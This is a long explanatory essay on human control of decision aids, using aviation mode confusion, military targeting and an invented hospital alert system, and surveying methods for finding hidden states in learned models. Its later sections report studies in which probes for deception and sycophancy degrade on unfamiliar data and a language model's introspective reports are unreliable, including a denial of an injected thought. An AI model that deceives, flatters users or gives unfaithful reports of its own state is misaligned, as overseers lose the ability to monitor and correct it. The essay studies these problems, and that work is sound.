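It also warns against reading too much into how often people follow a system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That figure could reflect a good tool or uncritical officers. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong.

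### Whether control requires understanding

Most learned aids are opaque, meaning that neither users nor developers can follow how an input leads to an output. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that people must understand how a system makes decisions to intervene effectively and so control it. The EDPS tends toward a similar view for high-stakes decisions. In credit scoring, for example, operators often have no natural baseline for judging a result, so the EDPS sees clear advantages in models that people can read, such as decision trees.

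But an explanation does not always give operators the understanding they need. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may reveal little about where it fails.

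Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can use opaque AI systems responsibly without seeing inside them. Experienced people regularly handle situations that no rulebook covers because they have learned to notice what matters, and they can apply the same ability to the machine. A skilled animal handler reads small cues about what the animal is doing and is likely to do next. An operator can similarly get to know a system, including the signs that it is near the limit of its abilities.

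Wood and Rebera think the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and their main example is a commander who faces more simultaneous threats than she can assess. She may hand some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise run out of judgement for critical decisions, and if neither colleagues nor more predictable systems can relieve her. Even then, she should not deploy it without a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. Superiors should take the decision away from people who cannot judge their own limits. Wood and Rebera present this as a complement to technical and institutional safeguards.

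The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Wood and Rebera still require knowing how a system fails, though not why it produced a particular output.

Their account is weakest on how an operator acquires that knowledge. They offer a philosophical argument and no experiment, and the evidence from aviation is discouraging. In the 1993 simulator study, experience had closed few of the pilots' knowledge gaps in unusual situations. On the invented ward, familiarity with the short morning silences misleads the nurse in the evening. Familiarity can also become outdated, because an update can change an aid overnight, which doesn't happen to a handler's animal. Wood and Rebera mention that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old one.

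What the operator must understand depends on the error they have to catch. To cope when alerts stop, the nurse would need to know only that dismissing an alert stops further ones, and for how long, not how the network arrived at a risk score. Sometimes, however, the operator can recognize a wrong recommendation only by knowing at least part of the reason for it. A low score based on yesterday's blood test looks the same as one based on today's, so the nurse needs to see which results the aid used.

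### When authority exists only on paper

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a decision aid can reduce a person's authority to a formality, even though it only advises and the person decides. They call this a "procedural façade of control" and identify lack of time as its main cause.

Sometimes the situation leaves little time. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and some planners hope that AI could detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. But even a very accurate detector may occasionally raise a false alarm, and acting on it could start a nuclear war. So somebody has to verify the warning, which may use up all the time the faster detection gained.

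In other cases the organisation creates the shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues rely on reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call about systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the same reports, about one in ten of the system's results was wrong. Whether or not these reports are accurate, any organisation that speeds up recommendations without adding reviewers leaves less time to review each one.

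To prevent this, Amoroso and colleagues propose that decision-makers must be able to check whether what the system reports is true, form a considered judgement of its advice, estimate the real effects of following it, and filter what it gives them. They would support this with interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training in scepticism.

Wood has a similar worry, although he defends some autonomous weapons. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people offload their will onto, and he considers decision aids the typical case of offloading. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas an aid gives its recommendation first and so influences everything the person thinks afterwards. This contrast does not always hold, since a commander can set a weapon's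 limits carelessly and a nurse can examine an alert with care. Wood accepts that design and training make a large difference.

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that the problem is the form of the advice. A targeting aid combines data into a finished target profile, and the person who approves it never sees the context that gave the data their meaning. A tool that only displays the information leaves the judgement to its user. If Villar is right, extra time will not help a reviewer who sees only the profile. A hospital alert that shows only a coloured flag has the same problem.

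The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises these questions, though the facts are still incomplete. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that at least 123 children died and that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline overstates the role of AI, which the findings list as one cause among several.

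According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven, an AI-supported targeting system, had recommended the strike site, and a UN mission put the number of deaths at 157. In October, the retired US general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so AI's role remained unresolved.

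Even if Petraeus is right, investigators would still need to establish whether that person could see how old the images were, had time to check them, and could have stopped the strike by objecting. The US military has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), so someone will have to supervise the AI verification too.

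### A control claim for the hospital aid

A control claim for the invented ward has to state which errors the nurse must catch, what sign should alert the nurse, how quickly the nurse must respond and what action to take. It also has to state the working conditions, because a nurse with four patients can do more for each than a nurse with twelve. The claim below and its figures are invented. It covers one version of the aid and a trained nurse who looks after eight patients at night.

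| Error the nurse must catch | Sign | Time limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid raises an alert for a patient who is not deteriorating | Vital signs taken after the alert are normal for this patient | 10 minutes after the alert | Dismiss the alert |
| After a dismissal, the aid stays silent while the patient gets worse | Vital signs at a routine check are outside the patient's limits | 1 hour after they leave those limits | Call the doctor, whatever the aid shows |
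| The aid rates a patient as low risk on the basis of old results | The record shows when the last results arrived | Before the nurse relies on the rating | Take vital signs and ask the doctor for new tests |

The hospital can test part of this claim on paper, before observing any nurses. Suppose nurses on the ward take vital signs every four hours, at eight, midnight and four. If a nurse dismisses the alert at eight and the patient gets worse at ten, the sign isn't available until midnight, an hour past the limit, so the claim about silence after a dismissal fails. The hospital must then check such patients more often, give the nurse another sign, or stop counting on the nurse to catch this error.

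The Boston evaluation had about 24 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, if each check took five minutes (an invented figure), the nurse would spend about two hours checking false alerts for every true one. If the night shift does not leave time for this, the ten-minute limit is unrealistic.

The hospital must also ask whether each action works in practice. If doctors tend not to come when the aid shows no alert, calling them is a pseudo-option. If managers rate nurses by how quickly they clear alerts, nurses have a reason to skip the check. To meet the tracing condition, the hospital should name a person who knows the aid's limits and accepts responsibility for its use on the ward.

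The claim should not cover errors that the operator has no way to detect. A nurse with eight patients cannot notice that the aid misses deterioration more often in one group of patients than in another, because the difference shows up only across hundreds of records. The hospital has to give the job of checking for it to someone who sees those records.

The claim still doesn't state how long the aid can stay silent after the nurse dismisses an alert. If it were ten minutes, the aid would soon alert again and the nurse would have little to catch. The developers cannot find the answer in their design documents. Until someone finds it by other means, the hospital cannot say how long the nurse has to watch a patient without the aid's help.

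## Check whether the display shows enough to predict the machine

An airliner is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute towards a limit of 27,000 feet. As it gets close, the autopilot switches by itself to a mode called Capture, which levels the aircraft off gently. Air traffic control then asks for a lower altitude, and the pilot enters it. The aircraft may descend to the new altitude, or it may keep climbing without any limit. The outcome depends on how the new altitude compares with the altitude at which the aircraft began to level off, which no cockpit display shows.

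Asaf Degani, who had helped to analyse the cruise control, and the computer scientist Michael Heymann described this autopilot. The figures come from John Rushby of the research institute SRI International, who modelled the same autopilot. Like the driver with the cruise control, a pilot could know the rule and still be unable to apply it. *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007) sets out Heymann and Degani's method for finding such faults on paper, before anyone flies the aircraft.

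### Four descriptions

The method starts with the machine model, whose events include both the operator's actions and automatic changes. When event e occurs in state q, the machine moves to state δ(q, e). The model is deterministic if there is only one next state for every q and e.

The engineer then describes the task, because the task determines which differences between states matter. The engineer groups states that call for the same understanding or response into one class. The operator must always know which class the machine is in, but need not distinguish the states within it. For a gearbox, the classes might be the gears. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, point out that these classes are the analyst's hypothesis about what the operator must distinguish. If the analyst leaves out a distinction that matters, a poor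 display can pass the check.

The other two descriptions are the display and the user model. The display determines which states look different, and the user model may refer only to things the operator can see or do.

The engineer now starts the machine model and the user model in matching states and gives them the same events. The engineer records every pair of states the models reach at the same time. The display is adequate if, in every pair, the two models agree on the current class and on what the operator can do next.

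### Three faults

Heymann and Degani distinguish three ways in which the models can disagree.

A machine is in an error state when the operator has reason to believe it is in one mode but it is in another. Bolton and colleagues describe an infusion pump, a device that delivers medicine into a vein, whose screen normally showed one of three messages during delivery. Checking a formal model showed that pressing a function key could replace the message while medicine was still flowing. A nurse who relied on the message would conclude that the pump had stopped.

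In a restricting state, the operator can trigger a change that the user model does not contain. The Airbus crew at Bangalore was probably in this position, because setting a lower altitude also activated a mode the pilot did not expect.

An augmenting state is the reverse, where the user model contains a change that the machine will not make. Bolton and colleagues give an example from telephones with call waiting. A caller worried about a friend on the line puts the friend on hold and rings the emergency number. The caller then tries to put the operator on hold to pass on instructions to the friend, but the telephone does not allow this for emergency calls, although it does for all others.

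### The gearbox

Heymann and Degani's main teaching example is a vehicle transmission with three gears, Low, Medium and High. The driver shifts up or down with a lever. The transmission has eight internal states, three in Low, two in Medium and three in High, and it also moves between them automatically. The driver must know which gear the vehicle is in and which gear the next push of the lever will select.

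The obvious display has three modes, one for each gear. It always shows the current gear correctly, but it fails the test because the driver cannot predict what a push of the lever will do. The same push from the same displayed gear can lead to different gears, depending on the internal state.

The user model for a display with four modes gives a single result for every push, but that result can be wrong. When the engineer runs the user model beside the machine model, some sequences of events end with the display showing High while the machine is in Medium. This error state is arguably worse than the ambiguity of the three-mode display, because the driver has no reason to doubt what the display shows.

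A display with eight modes would be adequate, but it would show the driver differences that may not matter. To find the smallest adequate display, Heymann and Degani work out which internal states can share an indication. Two states q and r can share one if they belong to the same class and if every event e that can occur in both leads to states δ(q, e) and δ(r, e) that can also share one.

Eight states form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The engineer crosses out every pair whose states are in different gears, which removes 21 and leaves seven. If an event leads from a remaining pair to one already crossed out, the engineer crosses out the remaining pair too, and repeats this check until nothing changes. This removes three more. The four pairs left show that three states can share one indication and two others can share another. The remaining three states need one each, so five indications suffice.

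A designer working by intuition would be unlikely to choose five indications for three gears. Two states in the same gear may need different indications because the lever will have a different effect in each, even though the vehicle currently behaves the same in both.

### Why training cannot repair the display

Heymann and Degani say that no training or manual can make up for a display that omits a deciding state. Their reason is logical and holds however well people learn. Suppose the same action has different results in two states that look identical to the operator. Instructions in a manual can rely only on what the operator can see, so they must give the same prediction for both states, and that prediction will be wrong in one of them. The manual could list both results as possible, but the operator would still not know which to expect. Pilots of the 737 MAX had this problem when they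 pulled the control column without knowing which source was trimming the aircraft.

The argument has limits, because an operator can sometimes reconstruct a missing state from memory. A pilot who happened to read the altimeter just as Capture mode began would know the reference altitude. But a design that depends on this requires the pilot to notice and remember a number that seems unimportant at the time, as the driver with the cruise control had to remember a set speed. Memory doesn't help when the state changes without any visible event.

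Training can also teach operators to avoid the action. For example, an airline could forbid pilots from entering a new altitude during Capture mode. That may be a sensible precaution while the manufacturer corrects the display, but it removes an action from the task without helping the pilot predict that action's result.

### A state table for the hospital aid

The table below describes a simplified version of the invented hospital aid, in which results do not start or stop arriving while an alert is on the screen.

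| State | Screen | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| W: watching | No alert | If danger signs appear, the aid goes to A1 when fresh results are arriving and to A2 when they are not |
| A1: alert, fresh results arriving | Alert | Dismissing the alert leads to S1 |
| A2: alert, no fresh results arriving | Alert | Dismissing the alert leads to S2 |
| S1: short silence | No alert | The aid returns to W after 10 minutes |
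| S2: long silence | No alert | The aid returns to W after 6 hours |

The classes follow from the control claim, which gives the nurse one hour to respond once a patient's vital signs leave their limits. In W and S1, the aid will alert the nurse well within that hour, so these two states can form one class. S2 needs its own class because the nurse has to watch the patient without the aid's help. In both A1 and A2, an alert is waiting.

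The five states form ten pairs, and only two of those pairs, A1 with A2 and W with S1, are in the same class. A1 and A2 need different indications because dismissing the alert leads to S1 from one and to S2 from the other. W and S1 can share an indication because the only change from S1 is a return to W. The nurse therefore needs four indications, but the screen provides two.

On the evening when the patient got worse, the nurse's user model was that the aid stays on watch except when it gives an alert, which a button postpones briefly. At eight o'clock, the nurse saw an alert and the aid was in A2. Within ten minutes of the nurse pressing the button, the user model was back on watch, but the aid was in S2. The user model and the aid stayed in that error state until two in the morning.

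The calculation also shows that a sign that lit up only during a long silence would only partly fix the display. The nurse would learn that the aid was silent, but only after pressing the button. A1 and A2 would still look the same, so the nurse could not predict the result in time to decide to leave the alert on.

Unlike the pilot, the nurse can find the deciding fact outside the display, because the patient's record shows when the last results arrived. If the hospital knew the rule, it could train nurses to check the record before dismissing an alert. But this would add a step to every dismissal, including the many dismissals of false alerts, so nurses would probably skip it on a busy night.

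### Letting a computer search for surprises

An engineer can check five states by hand but needs a computer for larger systems. In model checking, a program tests whether a stated condition holds in every state that a formal model can reach. If the condition fails in some state, the program prints a sequence of events that leads to that state.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this technique to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet in an MD-88. The captain had set that altitude, which armed a function that stops the climb there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and, as designed, disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off.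 Because the function was already disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The only sign of the danger was a small window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. As they passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: which of four modes controlled the climb, and whether the function was armed. He gave the pilot's mental model one variable, whether the aircraft would stop climbing at the chosen altitude. In this model, a pilot who arms the function expects it to stay armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. The two models agree when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop climbing there if and only if the function is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off.

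The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The violation occurs when the pilot arms the function, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb. The same sequence had occurred in the simulator.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand, and had proposed a repair that keeps the function armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby put the repair into his model, the program found that telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude now disarmed the function, though the pilot would think it was still armed. He reversed that part of the repair, and the program then found that if the pilot pressed the arming button again during the levelling-off, the function disarmed but the aircraft levelled off anyway. After he made the model ignore the button during that phase,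 the program searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement. The repair had introduced a fault that two experts did not report, even in so small a system, which is a good reason to repeat the check after every change.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at any moment, which produced many disagreements between the belief and the machine's state. He then added a light that is on exactly when the function is armed and had the pilot look at it before every action. With these changes, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise. This result depends on the pilot looking at the light, and pilots seldom look at the mode codes they already have.

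Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he presented it as a demonstration. He also left out speeds and exact altitudes, so the model allows sequences that physics would prevent. For the kind of condition he checked, these extra sequences can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real disagreement, provided the model includes everything the real system can do. A test pilot behaves much more like an airline pilot than the single variable that represents the pilot in the model, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby therefore recommends using the method in addition to experiments with people. The method cannot detect that an operator is overloaded or has trouble recalling the right mental model.

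### How large a system the check can handle

Each variable added to a model multiplies the number of combinations to search, and the search can soon exceed the computer's memory. In their 2013 review, Bolton and colleagues identify this problem, known as "state explosion", as a major obstacle. Continuous quantities, such as temperature or speed, are especially difficult, and the techniques of the time could handle no more than about six. Methods that model the operator's understanding as well as the machine reach their limits sooner, so most published examples are simple.

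In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014) studied a partial model of the Boeing 777 autopilot. The model had 38 tables of rules and was too large to analyse whole, so they analysed parts of it and simplified the data. They found a potential mode confusion in the part that controls airspeed. Their program reduced one of the models they analysed from 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions to a user model with 25 states and 180 transitions.

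That is a large reduction, but 25 states are still a lot for a person to track. Rushby suggests measuring the load on the operator by the size of the simplest adequate user model. If even that model is too complicated to learn, the designer has to simplify the machine or show more of its state. Improvements in computers and tools since 2014 have not raised the limit on how complicated a model a person can learn.

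Checking a system in parts can miss surprises that arise from the interaction between two parts that each passed. On the MD-88, the captain's problem came from how the climb modes and the arming function affected each other. An engineer dividing up a system should therefore keep functions that can change each other's state in the same part.

Another approach is to sample sequences instead of searching them all. Cui (2024), in *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, did this for a gear lever that Fiat Chrysler introduced in the mid-2010s. The lever springs back to the centre after each movement, so its position does not show the gear. A driver in neutral who pushes the lever up once may think the car is in park when it is in reverse. The manufacturer recalled more than 1.1 million vehicles after numerous accidents.

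Cui argues that exact state machines misrepresent people's mental models, which are often vague. Her tool gives the driver a degree of belief in each gear, from 0 to 1, and compares the gear the driver believes in most with the actual gear. It ran 1,000 random sequences of ten events in 25 seconds and found the confusion between park and reverse. This is a modest test, because the confusion was already known from the accidents and the degrees of belief were assumed rather than measured. Random sampling can also miss a rare sequence that an exhaustive search would find.

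A demonstration at the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting* also applied model checking to healthcare, in a service that monitors patients at home using an app for the patient, AI in the cloud and clinicians in their offices. The program checks whether the design of the workflow keeps clinicians aware of a patient's risk. This can reveal, for example, an alert that reaches nobody. But the check can account for the AI's behavior only to the extent that somebody has described that behavior.

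### A complete and deterministic machine model

For learned systems, the most important assumption is that the engineer has a complete and deterministic model of the machine. Unlike the designers of an autopilot, who can in principle list its states, the developers of a learned aid have no list of the states that arose in training.

We could write the state table for the hospital aid only because we invented the example and know its hidden rule. Suppose the hospital's engineers, who did not know the rule, had watched the aid on a few mornings and concluded that every silence lasts ten minutes. Their table would have had three states: watching, alert and short silence. Watching and short silence could share an indication, so the screen's two existing indications would have been enough. The display would have passed the check, and the nurse would still have made the same mistake in the evening.

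A pass therefore means only that the display is adequate for the states in the model. *HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing how people interact with small drones, makes the same point about formal methods in general. It adds that in a new field, models of how people will use or misuse a system are unlikely to be complete or correct. A failure is more informative than a pass because it comes with a sequence of events that an engineer can try on the real system.

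A dosing aid shows how such a list can miss a state. The aid checks incoming data and warns the clinician about problems. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* reports a test of it on 60 simulated patients, with errors deliberately added to their data. In four cases the aid's advice did harm, and each time its checks had missed the problem, such as a mislabelled sample or a rounded sampling time. A machine model with one state for sound data and another for flagged data would leave out the state in which the data are wrong and no warning appears. That state is dangerous because the aid's designers rely on the clinician to make the final decision with the warnings in view.

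A learned aid can also appear non-deterministic even if it is deterministic. A trained network whose weights no longer change will usually compute the same output from exactly the same input. But the hospital aid's input is a patient's whole record, and no engineer could give every possible record its own state. The engineer has to group records into a few states, and if the grouping ignores something that affects the aid's response, the same event will seem to have different results, as it did for the driver with the cruise control.

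Even written rules can leave this kind of gap. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) checked a specification for a driver-assistance system and found 23 transitions that violated determinism, all caused by three major ambiguities, so two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that behave differently. Another 52 transitions had faults in how the system communicates its state to the driver.

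Some unpredictability is harmless. The test used by Combéfis and colleagues requires that the operator always knows exactly which commands are possible and is never surprised by an observation. The system may behave non-deterministically as long as some user model still meets these requirements. For instance, if the aid's short silence varied between nine and eleven minutes, the nurse could treat every short silence alike. The difference between ten minutes and six hours matters because it changes whether the nurse can rely on the aid at all.

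Engineers can use the requirement for determinism to test their own model. If the ward's records show that the aid alerted again ten minutes after one dismissal but stayed silent for hours after another, although the patient's danger signs persisted both times, a model with only one kind of silence is wrong. The records would not explain the difference, so the engineers would have to experiment on the aid, changing one part of a patient's record at a time.

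## Search the learned system for states nobody designed

Training adjusts a network's weights, and the network uses them to compute numbers called activations from each input. Neither the weights nor the activations are labeled to show where one way of behaving ends and another begins, so engineers who want a state table have to build it from experiments.

### What takes the place of a mode

Several things in a trained system can act as modes. Some switch abruptly, as an autopilot's modes do, and others change gradually.

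| What changes the behaviour | Sharp or gradual | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A region of inputs, such as patients with no fresh results | Either | Pairs of tests that differ in one input |
| Memory, or the conversation so far | Often gradual, but sharp if one event triggers it, such as a dismissal | The same request after different histories |
| A persona or strategy | Personas are gradual, strategies often sharp | Measurements of activations, or many runs of one task |
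| Continued learning in service | Usually gradual | The same tests repeated on different dates |
| Routing between models | Sharp | A log of which model answered |

In *Behavior Uncloning*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that learned from a mixture of demonstrations to pass a knife both handle-first and blade-first. A test that only counted completed handovers would miss the difference. To suppress the blade-first handover, they trained a classifier to recognise each way of doing a task and used it to adjust the robot's weights. Across eight tasks, the share of runs that finished the task in an acceptable way rose by an average of 44 percentage points. But the method needs examples labelled by how the task was done, so someone must already have identified the different ways of doing it.

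Personas have less clear boundaries. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a language model had moved from its usual character. They built on the "persona vectors" of 2025, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and a model can be anywhere along it. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the average activations with those from ordinary answers. The difference gave them a direction that leads away from the usual helpful assistant.

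In simulated long conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near their usual character, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The apparent slow drift may therefore be largely a reaction to the current message, although that message also depends on what came before.

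### Grouping a network's activations

If a system behaves in distinct ways, its activations may fall into distinct groups, which Remman and Lekkas (2024) call behaviour modes. Their paper, *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, studies a small network that drives a simulated car out of a valley. From some positions the car can go straight up the right-hand hill, but from others it must first climb the left-hand hill to gain energy. They ran the network from 100 starting points, recorded 64 activations at every step, compressed these to 13 numbers and grouped the stretches of each run that followed similar paths.

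This produced 42 groups. In one group, the car normally accelerated to the right to reach the goal, but in one run it started right and then turned back. When Remman and Lekkas forced a single push to the left at the start of that run, the car reached the goal five steps sooner, so the grouping had led them to a weakness that nobody had designed.

But the number of groups depended on the analysis. Without the compression, the same data gave 17 groups, several of which mixed different behaviours. Remman and Lekkas also needed to understand the task to interpret the groups, and they accept that in such a simple task a person could have found the weakness by watching the car.

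A simulated moon lander was a clearer case of a system caught between modes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024) tested a network that averaged 206 points over 1,000 landings, where 200 counts as a success. In one situation, the network cycled through four groups of activations and hovered without ever landing. When the researchers steered the lander to a point where the activations resembled those of a successful run, the network landed it, and the score rose from -58 to 228. They could also make a successful run fail by steering the lander to a point where the activations resembled those of a failed run. These results link the groups to outcomes, but the lander's new position and angle could explain the changes just as well as the network's new activations.

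Neither study had known states to check its results against. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) did, because it trained small language models on sequences from a process with four known hidden states. It sorted the activations into four groups and compared the rates of movement between groups with the true rates, where an error of 0 is a perfect match. When the symbols in the sequence gave clear signs of the state, the error was 0.114, against 0.379 for shuffled labels. When the signs were weak, the error was 0.360, about the same as for shuffled labels. Yet all the models predicted the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible, so an engineer cannot infer from good performance that the states can be recovered.

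An untrained network, with an error of 0.120, did nearly as well as a trained one when the signs were clear. So groups can reflect differences in the input rather than anything the system learned. On the invented ward, the activations might separate patients with fresh results from those without, even if the aid treated both alike. An engineer should run the same analysis on an untrained copy, then test whether the aid behaves differently across the groups.

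### Extracting a small automaton

A more ambitious method is to try to recover the whole state table, or automaton. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a program that checks how the network classifies particular sequences and proposes the smallest table that fits the results. The program then looks for a sequence on which the table and the network give different results, corrects the table and repeats the process. It cannot try every sequence, so it divides the network's internal states into regions and splits a region when two states in it turn out to behave differently.

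The resulting tables for nine networks trained on ten-state artificial languages agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 percent of test sequences. All but one of the tables had 10 or 11 states.

The method was also good at finding errors. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. The program soon found that the network also accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new error in 400 seconds. But the program never produced a usable table for this network. After about three minutes it proposed a table with 134 states that was hardly better than chance on the training examples, and then it ran out of time.

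For the hospital aid, an engineer would first have to choose the events that make up a sequence, such as danger signs, a dismissal, the arrival of results and the passing of ten minutes. If the engineer left out the arrival of results, the aid would seem to give inconsistent answers, which this method cannot handle. Even with the right events, the table would need about 36 states to count through a six-hour silence in ten-minute steps. The engineer could merge these into one state, but only after recognising what they had in common.

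Engineers can build a table from logs with much less effort, and without access to the network. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automata from Agent Traces* for AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Their method built tables of 7 to 43 states from twelve sets of logs, taking about a tenth of a second or less for each. Each state is the agent's last type of action, which keeps the tables small but leaves out any hidden state that does not affect which action follows which. In the ward's log, a short silence and a long one would both appear as a dismissal followed by an alert, unless the engineer also recorded the time between them.

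Such a table can also miss a change of model. In three customer-service tests, one table built from the logs of four language models fitted each model perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the order of actions more than the model does. A supplier could therefore route requests to another model without adding a state to the table.

The statistics attached to each state are more informative. Cho and colleagues used them to predict which runs would fail, and measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random failing run above a random successful one (0.5 is guessing). The predictions scored 0.94 on telephone-company support and 0.80 on software repair. They also tested a simple monitor for software repair, but flagging every run would have scored slightly higher on the measure they used for it. The monitor caught 95.5 percent of failing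 runs about a third of the way through, but 84 percent of all runs failed.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a network's activations whether some property is present. To train one, an engineer needs access to the activations and examples labelled with and without the property. Probes are therefore useful for detecting a state that somebody already suspects, but much less useful for finding one that nobody has thought of.

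A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new data resemble its training examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on a model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Familiar kind of data | New kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.722 |
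| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The deception probe made no ranking errors on familiar data, but on new data it ranked an honest example above a deceptive one more than a quarter of the time. Of the two sources of new data, the best probe scored 0.992 on the one whose format was close to the training examples, but none scored above 0.706 on the one in which the model played characters with a reason to lie. A similar probe in an earlier study of a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.964 on those role-playing examples, so larger models may be easier to probe. Bajwa and Poesio did not check separately whether the sycophancy probes can tell sycophancy from honest agreement, so these probes may partly be detecting any reply that echoes the user.

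*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined why probes that predict correct answers fail on new tasks. A probe trained on the new task could still perform well, so the information was still there, but its relation to the activations had changed. Long reasoning can have a similar effect. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model answered, whether it would succeed. When the model was set to reason at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a more flexible one 0.76. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes also struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A hospital that validated a probe on short morning records should therefore test it again on the long records of patients who have been on the ward for weeks.

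An accurate reading of a model's state may still predict little about what the model will do next. Lu and colleagues asked a model harmful questions after it had played different roles. Its distance from the usual assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The measurement is better at identifying low-risk states, since models close to their usual character very rarely gave harmful answers. Keeping the activations within the normal range reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts designed to provoke them, with no loss on tests of ability.

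### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An engineer can look for inputs unlike those the system has handled before, rather than for a particular state, using only a record of normal use. Cho and colleagues replayed logs from one application through a table built from another, and could always tell the two apart. When they disturbed logs from the same application, the AUROC was at least 0.917. Logs from another application are an easy test, though, and an abnormal log can pass as normal if each step from one action to the next is familiar.

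Such a detector would not have helped the nurse. Patients with and without fresh results both appear throughout the aid's training records, so nothing about the evening's patient was unfamiliar. These detectors can warn that the aid is working outside its tested conditions, but they cannot find a state that occurs every day.

### Asking the system

This search would be far simpler if a system could report its own state. A language model can always produce such a report, but it is hard to know whether the report depends on the state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the state. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as "dust", added it to the model's activations while the model was answering, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

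Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials with the best settings. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A positive report was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was not good evidence that there was none. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

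Other experiments give very different rates. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight openly available models whether their computation had changed, and none did better than chance, although the information was present inside them. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not there had been an injection, but other prompts raised its accuracy to as much as 84 percent. Rates also vary by concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model detected 258 of 500 concepts less than 32 percent of the time.

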